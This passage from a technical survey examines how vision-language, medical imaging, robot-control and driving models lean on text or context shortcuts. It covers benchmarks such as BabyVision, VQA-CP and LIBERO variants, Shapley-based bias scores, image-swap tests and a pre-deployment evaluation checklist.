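Another approach is to choose tasks whose answers a model can hardly predict from language alone. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 questions of 22 kinds, many based on materials for children under 12. The tasks include counting stacked blocks, finding two identical figures and following a tangled line to its end, which a model can't do by recalling a stored fact.

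The researchers tested 11 leading models three times each, in January 2026 or earlier, and also tested 16 adults with university degrees. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 14.2% |
| Connecting lines to their endpoints | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% | 8.8% |
| Counting 3D blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
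| Finding the same figure | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| Logical patterns | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% | 19.1% |

About a third of the questions were multiple choice. If each had four options, guessing on them would earn about 9% overall, so Claude Opus 4.5 scored not far above guessing. The models did better on patterns that follow a rule they could put into words.

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models scored below the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 percentage points, or four questions, below typical six-year-olds. All the children came from a single school population.

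Scores have risen quickly since then. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *BabyVision* page listed Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 at 68.5%, almost 19 points above Gemini 3 Pro's earlier result but still well below the adult average. The January scores are therefore a poor guide to current models.

Low scores on these tasks are hard to explain with a language prior, but they don't show where perception fails. Based on an analysis of the models' errors, Chen and colleagues believe that the models lose visual detail by turning shapes and lines into words. A direct test of this would have the same model answer without words.

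Chen and colleagues come close to this with a second benchmark, in which image generators draw the solution. The best generator, NanoBanana-Pro, scored 18.3% overall and 0% on mazes and connecting lines. If putting the solution into words were the main obstacle, drawing it should have helped more. But the two benchmarks used different models and scoring methods, and they warn against comparing the results directly.

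The errors also show why a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a model looked at the image. In one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro had to follow tangled lines from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. It said the cup's line curved down and ran along the outside of the maze to the green bin, but the line leads to the blue one. The explanation reads as if the model traced the cup's line throughout, but at some crossing the model switched to a different line.

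Even a correct explanation wouldn't show how the model reached its answer, because a model can write one to fit an answer it reached another way. In an extreme case, the mirages described earlier, models described images that nobody had supplied. A better check is to reroute one line in the picture and see whether both the explanation and the answer change accordingly.

### Dividing an answer between text and image

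Shapley values can be computed from a model's outputs under different inputs, whereas probes and attention experiments require access to its internal states. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. Here, the players are parts of the input, and a part's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that part is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parts.

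Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues use Shapley values to calculate a language prior bias score, or LPB, for each answer. They first record the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options when it receives only the text, written p_LM. They then hide different parts of the full input and measure how close the model's probabilities are to p_LM. For a set of visible parts S, the value function is

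v(S) = KL(p_LM ‖ p_∅) − KL(p_LM ‖ p_S).

Here p_S is the model's distribution over the options when only S is visible, and p_∅ is its distribution when all the players are hidden. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The visible parts move the model towards its text-only answer when v(S) is positive and away from it when v(S) is negative. Calculating v(S) doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

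With just two players, text and image, suppose that v(text) = 0.6, v(image) = −0.3 and v(both) = 0.1. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Change from text | Change from image |
|---|---|---|
| Text first | 0.6 | 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 |
| Image first | 0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The two averages add up to v(both), as Shapley values always do. The text moves the model towards the text-only answer, and the image moves it away. LPB combines the two contributions, φ_T for text and φ_V for the image:

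LPB = φ_T − [ln(1 + e^(−φ_V)) − ln 2].

In the example, this gives 0.5 − [ln(1 + e^0.4) − ln 2] = 0.5 − 0.22 = 0.28. A higher score means the answer depends more on the text.

The term in brackets is a smooth version of a simpler rule that credits the image only when it opposes the prior. The simpler rule would subtract the full 0.4 and give a score of 0.1. Although the two formulas differ noticeably here, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues found that they rank real answers in almost the same order. The smooth version can also serve as a training objective.

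In practice, each word or word fragment of the question is a player, as is each block of neighbouring image patches. φ_T and φ_V are averages over the text players and image players, respectively. Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers estimate the values from 1,500 combinations, which takes about 23 seconds per question. A small network they trained to predict the values takes 0.13 seconds, and its LPB scores correlate at about 0.99 with those from the slower method.

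Parcalabescu and Frank's earlier measure, MM-SHAP, also uses Shapley values but ignores their signs. If the text contributed 0.5 and the image −0.4, it would attribute 0.5/0.9 = 56% of the total to the text and 44% to the image, the same shares as if the image had contributed +0.4. MM-SHAP can therefore show how much each input matters, but not whether the image opposed the prior or agreed with it.

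### What a high LPB score means

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tested LPB on 7,578 answers from nine models to VLind-Bench's final question. LPB's rank correlation with correctness was −0.568. Of the tenth of answers with the lowest LPB, 96% were correct, compared with 15% of the tenth with the highest. The AUROC was 0.835, so a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher LPB than a randomly chosen right one 83.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

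Part of this link is built into the test. VLind-Bench uses pictures for which the common-sense answer is wrong, and it offers only two options, "true" and "false". If a model's text-only answer is wrong, the model can be right only by switching to the other option when it sees the picture. LPB measures how far the model moves from its text-only answer, so it was almost certain to predict errors here.

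Another of the paper's experiments supports this reading. The researchers replaced the text-only answer in the value function with the correct one, so that the score measured movement away from the correct answer. On held-out VLind-Bench questions, this version predicted Qwen3-VL-8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.990, compared with 0.991 for the ordinary LPB. On these questions, moving towards the text-only answer is almost the same as moving away from the correct one.

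On ordinary questions, where the prior is often right, LPB is much less informative. For Qwen3-VL-8B, LPB's AUROC was 0.631 on POPE and 0.640 on yes/no questions from VQA v2. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues expected this, because errors on these datasets have many other causes. A useful baseline would check whether the model gives the same answer with and without the image. If this check predicts errors as well as LPB does, the Shapley calculation adds little to error detection, though it can still show which words and parts of the image had the most influence.

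LPB also gives the image no credit for confirming the prior. In the two-player version, v(text) is the highest value possible because the text alone reproduces the text-only answer exactly, so adding the image can only lower the value or leave it unchanged. A model that uses the image of a yellow banana to answer "yellow" may therefore score just as high as if it had ignored the image.

Average LPB scores shouldn't be used to rank models, because the scale depends on each model's own text-only probabilities. Qwen3-VL-32B and Tarsier-7B both had 68.65% accuracy on VLind-Bench, but their average LPB scores were −0.371 and −0.060.

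LPB's most important limitation for finding the cause of an error is that it can't distinguish failed perception from unused perception. The score is high when the image hardly changes the model's answer. That can happen because a purple banana is too dark to make out, or because the language model receives the colour but doesn't use it. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues say that LPB isn't meant to diagnose why vision fails. Their setup makes failed perception more likely, because they shrank the pictures for eight of the nine models to at most 160 pixels on the longer side. An evaluator who finds a high score on a wrong answer should first repeat the question with the full-size picture, then use a probe to check whether the missing detail reached the language model.

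## Checking whether text reliance predicts failure on new data

A common argument holds that a model that leans on text will fail once it leaves the benchmark. It has three premises:

1. The model's score rests partly on text cues.
2. Those cues change when people use the model.
3. The model's perception is too weak to take over.

If all three are true, accuracy falls. Suppose two models check chest X-rays for pneumonia, and each X-ray comes with a doctor's note. The note points to the right answer in 90% of the benchmark's cases but only 60% of cases at a clinic.

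| | Accuracy when the note is right | Accuracy when the note misleads | Benchmark | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 55% | 91.0% | 79.0% |
| Model B | 88% | 84% | 87.6% | 86.4% |

Model A is the better model on the benchmark but the worse one in the clinic, because it relies on text and the clinic's notes are less reliable than the benchmark's. The 40-point difference between Model A's first two columns is evidence that it relies on text. A blind test gives weaker evidence, because it shows only that the text could supply the answer. Checking whether the clinic's notes are less reliable requires data from the clinic. If they were as reliable as the benchmark's, Model A would still be the better choice.

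The third premise is the hardest to establish, because Model A's 55% could mean either that the note overrides what the model detects in the X-rays or that the model reads X-rays poorly. The fall in the clinic is the same either way, but an evaluator can distinguish the two explanations by deleting the note and retesting the same cases. Accuracy would rise to 85% under the first explanation and stay near 55% under the second.

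Performance can also fall on new data for reasons unrelated to text, such as a new hospital's different scanners, patients and labelling habits. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* cites a review in which 81% of published external validations of radiology algorithms showed a decline in performance, and about a quarter showed a drop of at least 0.10 in AUROC. Many radiology algorithms take only images, so the loss of a text cue can't explain a decline in their performance.

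A model whose score stays stable on new data may still rely on shortcuts, because the new data may contain the same cues. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examined this with models that answer questions about text. On many new datasets, models that relied less on shortcuts tended to rank higher, but on some, rank was unrelated to shortcut reliance, and these datasets were less informative than the original test data. Different datasets also contained the same types of shortcut.

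### VQA-CP

VQA-CP changes the text cue between training and test but keeps the same kind of picture. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) built it in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* by pooling the training and validation questions of VQA and grouping them by opening words and correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white". They then put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. As a result, if "white" is a correct answer to "What color is the" questions in training, it is never correct for those questions in the test.

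The researchers trained and tested each model on the ordinary split and again on the new one. These are the results for the version built from VQA v2:

| Model | Ordinary split | VQA-CP | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for each question type | 32.06% | 8.76% | 23.30 |
| Question-only model | 43.01% | 15.95% | 27.06 |
| The same design with simple image features | 51.61% | 19.73% | 31.88 |
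| Neural Module Networks | 51.62% | 27.47% | 24.15 |
| Stacked Attention Networks (SAN) | 52.02% | 24.96% | 27.06 |
| Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling (MCB) | 59.71% | 36.33% | 23.38 |

Unfamiliar kinds of picture can't explain these falls, so the falls are strong evidence for the first premise. SAN led the question-only model by 9.01 points on both splits, and MCB's lead grew from 16.70 to 20.38 points. For these two models, the image added at least as much after the shift as before it, so their scores fell because they lost the help they had been getting from the text.

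The design is less informative about real use because it reverses the cue instead of weakening it. On yes/no questions, SAN fell from 68.89% to 38.35%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the answers it had learned were misleading it. Few clinics or factories would produce such a complete reversal. Developers can also tune a fix to the reversal itself, a problem that affects some of the fixes discussed later.

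VQA-CP doesn't establish the third premise either. A model might detect that a plate is black but still answer wrongly because it learned in training that "black" is never the answer to this type of question. Agrawal and colleagues built a version of SAN that separates recognising what is in the picture from working out which answers are plausible. It beat the original on both versions of VQA-CP, which suggests that part of the failure lay in how SAN combined its inputs.

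The VQA-CP test is now mainly of historical interest. It reshuffles existing questions, so if a current VLM was trained on VQA v2, its training data probably included many of the test questions with their answers.

### Stress tests on medical questions

Medicine is a good place to test the argument, because case descriptions contain many clues and disease frequency varies between clinics. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. Each question combines a short case description with one or more images.

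| Model | NEJM with images | NEJM without | JAMA with images | JAMA without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2% | 25.3% | 38.2% | 32.6% |

The small falls on JAMA suggest that the case descriptions alone are enough to answer most of its questions. GPT-4o's large fall on NEJM doesn't necessarily mean that it used the images more than the other models did. On a subset of 175 questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image, it scored only 3.4% with the image removed, because it often refused to answer.

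Gu and colleagues altered the same 175 questions to break text cues. In one test they reordered the answer options, and in another they replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Random guessing would score 20%.

| GPT-5 on the 175 questions | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|
| Original options | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Options reordered | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| All four wrong options replaced | 20.0% | 90.9% |

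Without images, GPT-5 seems to have beaten guessing by relying on familiar sets of options, since its advantage disappeared when the wrong options changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also scored 4.0 and 6.3 points lower, respectively, after the reordering. Gu and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of shortcuts.

With images, however, neither change lowered GPT-5's accuracy. The rise to 90.9% shows little about perception, because irrelevant options are easy to rule out. Reordering the options is a cleaner test because it doesn't change their content, and it gave no sign that GPT-5 depended on their order when it had the image. But after reordering, GPT-5 answered only ten fewer questions correctly without images and eight more with them. Gu and colleagues say this increase may be due to chance, which could also explain much of the decrease.

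Replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" raised the models' accuracy by about 5 to 8 points. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models treated "Unknown" as a wrong answer that was easy to rule out, not as a way to abstain. Ruling out one of five options raises the chance of a lucky guess from 20% to 25%, which would account for most of the gain. The prompt also told the models to reply only with an option, which probably encourages mirages.

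In the last test, Gu and colleagues kept the text of 40 questions but replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, and o4-mini's by 34.2 percentage points, while GPT-4o's hardly changed.

Gu and colleagues take the drops in score as a sign of brittle associations between pictures and answers, but the scores also show that the models used the new pictures. If GPT-5 had repeated its original answers, it could have been right on at most 16.7% of the altered questions, the share it got wrong at first. It must therefore have switched to the new correct answer on at least 35% of them. Some of the remaining errors may come from harder pictures, as they acknowledge, and others from memorised answers to public questions. Counting how often a model repeats its old answer would help distinguish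 these two causes.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

These models were already old by 2026. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested newer open models with a more informative kind of swap. They asked 2,548 yes/no questions, most about whether a chest X-ray shows a particular finding, such as pneumonia. They then kept the question but substituted another patient's X-ray, for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite.

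A model that reads X-rays perfectly would keep all its answers after the first swap and change all of them after the second. Lotfinia and colleagues looked at the questions a system originally got right and defined the *swap specificity premium* as

premium = share changed by the opposite-answer swap − share changed by the same-answer swap.

The premium is zero for any system that answers from the question alone, whatever its usual answer. For the questions that need the image, the table also gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on "yes" questions and accuracy on "no" questions. A system that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure.

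| System | Changed, same answer | Changed, opposite answer | Premium in points | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 | 63.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 | 61.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50.0% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (text only) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 53.0% |
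| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 | 66.0% |

Gemma's premium differs slightly from the difference between its two rates because it leaves out cases that Gemma did not answer under both swaps.

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything. The first three models did use the X-rays, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the correct answer reversed. This is good evidence for the third premise, at least for these models. But text can't be the whole problem, because the image-only classifier also kept about 40% of its correct answers after the reversal. On a separate set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

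Part of the premium may come from shortcuts in the image. The replacement X-rays often showed a different view from the originals. The view can be a clue to how sick a patient is, because hospitals tend to use portable machines for sicker patients, and those machines mostly take one of the two views. When all the X-rays for a question had the same view, the premiums of the four systems that use the image ranged from 16.1 to 33.5 points, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 overall.

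The text-only model shows how much a score can change with how often "yes" is the correct answer, even when the model's medical ability stays the same. It answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about findings. It scored 91.8%, higher than Gemma, on a block of questions where every finding was present, but 46.4% on a block where "yes" was correct 46% of the time.

Removing the X-ray would have been a poor substitute for the swaps. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with one photograph of a cat, the three VLMs that use images answered "no" to every question about a finding that they answered. Their accuracy on those questions was therefore the share for which "no" was correct.

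They also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as the evidence. On 100 cases, the three VLMs that use images changed 20.5 to 27.7% of their correct answers, and the two radiologists changed 38.4% and 13.3% of theirs. When a model or a radiologist gives the same answer without the marked region, that answer may therefore rest on evidence elsewhere in the X-ray.

The swap results were similar on CheXpert, another collection of chest X-rays. Every system stayed in the same category, and the ranking by balanced accuracy was nearly identical. This shows that the method gives stable results. It doesn't show whether a low premium predicts failure when the text cues change, because Lotfinia and colleagues had balanced the "yes" and "no" answers in the same way for both collections.

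Neither medical study includes the strongest closed models of late 2026. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tests some of them on judging whether medical images line up, where a text cue can hardly help. GPT-6 Astra did well throughout, and Claude Fable 5.1 was best or second best in four of six conditions. Results for other models depended heavily on the prompt and on how the images were presented. In one condition, Claude Opus 5 caught 86.5% of the misaligned cases but accepted only 30.8% of the aligned ones. In another, it caught 92.3% and accepted 84.6%. We therefore can't safely assume that current models have weak perception, though a good result on one visual task is little evidence of how well a model reads X-rays.

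### Does measured reliance predict later failure?

Few studies have directly tested whether text reliance predicts failure on new data. The two closest use measures of reliance other than blind accuracy, so it is still unknown whether blind accuracy predicts such failure.

In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, the more convincing of the two studies, Mohammad and Younis (2026) asked open VLMs whether a named object was in a picture. They studied two cues that can mislead a model: surroundings that suggest an absent object, and writing inside the picture. To measure reliance on surroundings, they erased an object, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked whether the object was there. They then subtracted the model's error on a question about an unrelated object that was also absent from the edited picture. This removes the effects of the editing and of a general tendency to say "yes".

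Their prediction for a new dataset is

predicted error = E₀ + R₁d₁ + R₂d₂ + …,

where E₀ is the error on ordinary questions, R is the extra error when a cue misleads, and d is the share of new questions on which that cue misleads. In the pneumonia example, Model A has an R of 0.40 for the note. Moving from the benchmark to the clinic raises d from 0.1 to 0.4, which adds 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.12 to the error, the same 12 points as in the table.

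Models' reliance on words pasted into pictures predicted which of them would be misled by real stickers on objects, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across nine models not used to design the score. Mohammad and Younis also used the formula to choose a model for new photographs in which 80% of the questions were misleading. On two image collections, the chosen model had an error of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for the model with the lowest ordinary error. On a third collection, COCO, the formula did not improve the choice, although they had registered a prediction that it would.

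These results support the general argument, but both cues are in the image, so the results don't show that a language prior or a misleading note would behave the same way. Reliance on one cue also did not reliably predict reliance on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.34 and a confidence interval that includes zero. A single score for text reliance may therefore miss the cue that matters for a particular task.

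The method also needs 650 to 1,200 labelled examples from the new setting to calibrate the program that detects misleading cues. An evaluator with that many examples and only a few models to choose from could test the models on them directly.

The other study, *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), measured the share of visual claims in a model's written reasoning that matched a video or a walk through a building. Across eight models and three benchmarks, this share correlated at 0.83 with how well accuracy held up on new data. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

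Rahman and colleagues argue that ordinary accuracy can't explain the link, but in their own results accuracy and grounding rank the eight models in the same order on all three benchmarks. On the video benchmark STAR, the correlation with the size of the fall is −0.99 for grounding and −0.98 for accuracy, so better models may simply have done better on everything.

Blind accuracy may also predict failure poorly, because two models could do equally well from the notes alone even if only one of them follows the notes when the X-ray disagrees.

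Benchmarks that remove text clues give only indirect evidence. Singla and colleagues wrote new versions of benchmark questions from the images to limit such clues, and all eleven VLMs they tested did worse on them. Open models fell furthest, to 10–16%, while proprietary models fell to 27–38%. The models could have done worse because they lost the text clues, but the new questions may also have been harder to answer from the image.

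### A check before deployment

Since no general score can yet replace it, an evaluator should test the cues that a model will meet in its actual job:

1. **List the cues.** For an X-ray assistant, these might include the finding named in the question, the doctor's note, an earlier report, the order of the options and the usual frequency of the disease.
2. **Count how often each cue misleads,** both in the benchmark and in a sample from real use.
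3. **Break one cue at a time.** Reverse the note, for example, and leave everything else alone. As a control, rewrite the note to the same extent without changing what it implies.
4. **Run each version with and without the images,** and count refusals separately from wrong answers.
5. **Change the image under the same text,** using both same-answer and opposite-answer swaps.
6. **Estimate the error in use** from the measured effects and the real frequencies of the cues.

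*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* warns that robustness tests can diverge from clinical reality, partly because their data often differ from routine records in structure and completeness. The notes in the third step should therefore be ones that a doctor might write. Models also need tests on new scanners, noisy images, reworded reports and changes from year to year. According to *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, developers run such robustness tests only occasionally. These changes should be tested separately from the text cues so that a drop in performance caused by a new scanner isn't mistaken for text reliance.

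The fourth step gives two falls for each cue:

| Fall without images | Fall with images | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | The model can use the cue, but the image makes up for its loss |
| Large | Large | The model depends on the cue even when it has the image |
| Small | Large | The cue works only together with the image, or the edit made the task harder |
| Small | Small | The cue matters little |

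GPT-5's results with reordered options fit the first row, if the drop without images is real. Only the second row supports predicting failure from text reliance, and even then the image swaps are needed to check whether the model can read the image when it can't rely on the text.

A model's confidence is a poor substitute for these tests. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-32B's confidence averaged 82.3% for correct answers that changed when the marked region was removed and 93.5% for those that stayed the same. A hospital that trusted only the most confident answers would tend to select the ones least dependent on the marked evidence. Mohammad and Younis found that choosing a model by its confidence could give an error more than 40 points higher than the best model's when the picture contained text denying that a visible object was there.

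The evaluator should report all of these results by subgroup, because an average can hide a failure. For pneumonia and consolidation, the four systems that used the X-rays changed 67 to 92% of their correct answers after the opposite-answer swap. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of these systems changed only 2 to 6%. Gemma-4-26B changed 61.2% of its correct answers for patients under 50 and 48.3% for those aged 70 and over. That difference could come from the mix of findings in each age group, so the evaluator should compare age groups within the same finding where there are enough cases. A rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points with 36 answers and about 5 points with 400.

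## Running the same tests on robots, cars and audio models

In the tests so far, text was usually the shortcut and the image the neglected input. In other systems the roles change. A robot can tell from the scene what it usually does there and ignore the instruction. A driving model can continue the car's current motion and ignore the cameras. A model that takes in videos can name the sound an object usually makes without using the soundtrack. The same tests still work, but the evaluator has to choose different inputs to remove and contradict:

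| System and suspected shortcut | Remove | Contradict | Fair replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: the scene reveals the task | The instruction, but only to check the benchmark | The scene's usual task | An instruction for another task that is possible in the same scene |
| Robot: the instruction recalls a place | Nothing | The object's usual place | The same object somewhere else within reach |
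| Car: its motion predicts its path | The cameras | The current motion, with an obstacle ahead | Views of the same road from earlier drives |
| Audio questions: the text suggests the answer | The audio | The expected answer | Another recording of the same kind |
| Video with sound: the picture suggests the sound | The soundtrack | The visible event | The soundtrack of another video |

### When the scene gives away a robot's task

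A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and outputs a robot's movements. Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) of ten tasks each. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from tiny changes in where the objects start.

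Most LIBERO scenes also go with only one task, which makes the instruction redundant. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure this with *scene entropy*:

H = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s),

where p(s) is the share of training demonstrations in scene s, and p(t | s) is the share of those that show task t. If every scene has one task, H is zero and the instruction adds no information. LIBERO's value is 0.880 bits. Nearly all of this comes from the Goal suite, whose ten tasks share a scene and contribute (10/40) × log₂ 10 = 0.83 bits.

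Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, removed the instruction and measured how often three VLAs still completed the task:

| Model | With instruction, all suites | Without, all suites | Without, Object | Without, Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 98.2% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 56.6% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 26.8% | 3.4% |

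OpenVLA-OFT did as well on the Object suite without the instruction as with it (98.4%). On the Goal suite, it scored 10% without the instruction, which is what a robot would score if it always did the same task out of the ten.

These scores reflect the benchmark more than the models. A robot given no instruction has no correct action, so doing the scene's usual task is a reasonable guess, not a failure to follow instructions. A low score is also ambiguous, because π0 may handle an empty instruction badly. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0 with an added steering method completed 96.2% of the Object tasks when every instruction was a generic command like "do something". The steering and the wording may each explain part of the difference from 26.8%. To test the model itself, an evaluator has to replace the instruction with a different one.

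### Changing the instruction, the objects or the layout

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO by changing the appearance or position of objects, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. The models they tested had success rates above 90% on the original tasks but almost always failed when the objects had been moved or the task changed. When objects were moved in the Goal suite, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to 0% and that of π0.5 to 38%. In one example, the researchers took the salad dressing away, and the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. In another, it made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx".

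Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table shows success rates for two of them and the average fall for all ten:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | – |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 62.1 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 60.1 |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 39.8 |
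| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 29.7 |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 29.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 25.3 |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 23.1 |

Rewording the instruction keeps the task the same, so a model that ignores the instruction also passes. The small fall in success after rewording therefore doesn't show good language understanding. When Fei and colleagues also changed the goal, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task.

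Newer models score much higher on LIBERO-Plus, but the same caution applies. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall and 91.2% with reworded instructions. For another model, *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.03% overall and 83.86% with reworded instructions. It also notes that the comparison does not show that the model understands all language variations.

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) kept the scenes unchanged and wrote instructions for 59 other tasks that were physically possible in them. In a scene with k tasks, a model that ignores the instruction can succeed on at most 1/k of them. π0.5's success rate fell from 93.8% on the original tasks to 21.4% on the new ones. The model succeeded in 29.3% of attempts when the instruction named a different object, but in none of 260 attempts when the instruction named a different place to put the object.

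A failed attempt might only mean that the robot lacks the skill for the new task. Fang and colleagues therefore also recorded how often it did the scene's usual task instead, which is the robot equivalent of the bias rate. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, also gives new instructions in LIBERO's scenes:

| Model | Touched the requested object | Touched the usual object | Completed the requested task | Completed the usual task |
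|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT completed a task nobody had asked for in 78.6% of attempts, which poor motor skill can't explain. When the researchers also removed the usual object from the scene on one suite, the three models' average success on the requested task rose from 20% to 40%. Part of that gain may come from having fewer wrong objects to pick up.

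### When the instruction is the shortcut

A robot that responds to a new instruction may still not be using its cameras to find the object. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, distinguish a *scene shortcut*, in which the scene determines where the arm goes, from an *instruction shortcut*, in which the object's name sends the arm to the place where that object stood in training. Telling them apart takes two tests:

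| What guides the arm | Same instruction, object moved | Same scene, another object requested |
|---|---|---|
| Scene shortcut | Goes to the object's old place | Goes to the original object's place |
| Instruction shortcut | Goes to the object's old place | Goes to the new object's place in training |
| Grounding | Goes to the object | Goes to the new object |

Moving the object reveals both shortcuts but can't distinguish between them. Using the second test, Zhang and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA took the scene shortcut, while π0 and π0-FAST took the instruction shortcut, as did π0.5 in most attempts.

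π0.5 did reach the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts by a strict count. To find out why it usually failed, the researchers blocked two routes by which the instruction affects the movement. When they stopped the image tokens from drawing on the instruction, the arm never reached the moved object. When they instead stopped the movement tokens from drawing on the instruction directly, it reached the object 64 times. π0.5 was therefore using the object's real position, but the remembered place usually outweighed it. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route left 199 of 200 reaches intact, so an ordinary test would never have revealed the conflict.

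Training in scenes with several possible tasks makes the instruction necessary, but it doesn't remove the instruction shortcut. RoboFollow's training scenes have an entropy of 3.782 bits. Its *intent score* measures whether the robot goes for the right object or action, even if the grasp fails. Averaged over four kinds of scene, π0.5 scored about 92% in familiar layouts when given the instruction and 15% when the instruction was empty, so it had learned to use the words. Its score fell to 56% when objects swapped places and to 39% when the instruction combined familiar words in new ways.

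Reliance on shortcuts depends on the model as well as its training data. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that models trained on the same demonstrations can differ substantially in how much they rely on shortcuts, and that replacing the VLM inside SmolVLA was enough to change its robustness. An evaluator therefore can't infer a robot's behaviour from its dataset alone.

### A car's own motion

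A car can't change its speed or direction instantly, so its current motion is a good predictor of where it will be in a few seconds. At speed v and constant acceleration a, it travels vt + ½at² in t seconds, so a car moving at 10 m/s and braking steadily at 1 m/s² will cover 30 − 4.5 = 25.5 metres in the next three seconds. In recorded drives, the motion also reflects what the human driver saw. If the driver has already begun to brake for a red light, a model can predict the stop without detecting the light.

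Researchers used to test driving models on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, by measuring how far a model's planned path was from the path the human driver took. An earlier study had shown that a small network given only the car's motion and past path could match the best models. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past path from the inputs, because the compared models did not receive it, and kept the car's speed, acceleration, turning and navigation command.

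| Model and input | Average distance from human path | Paths that hit the road edge |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 8.62% |
| Small network, car's motion only | 0.35 m | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and motion | 0.46 m | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras and motion | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| VAD, blank images and motion | 0.46 m | 3.71% |

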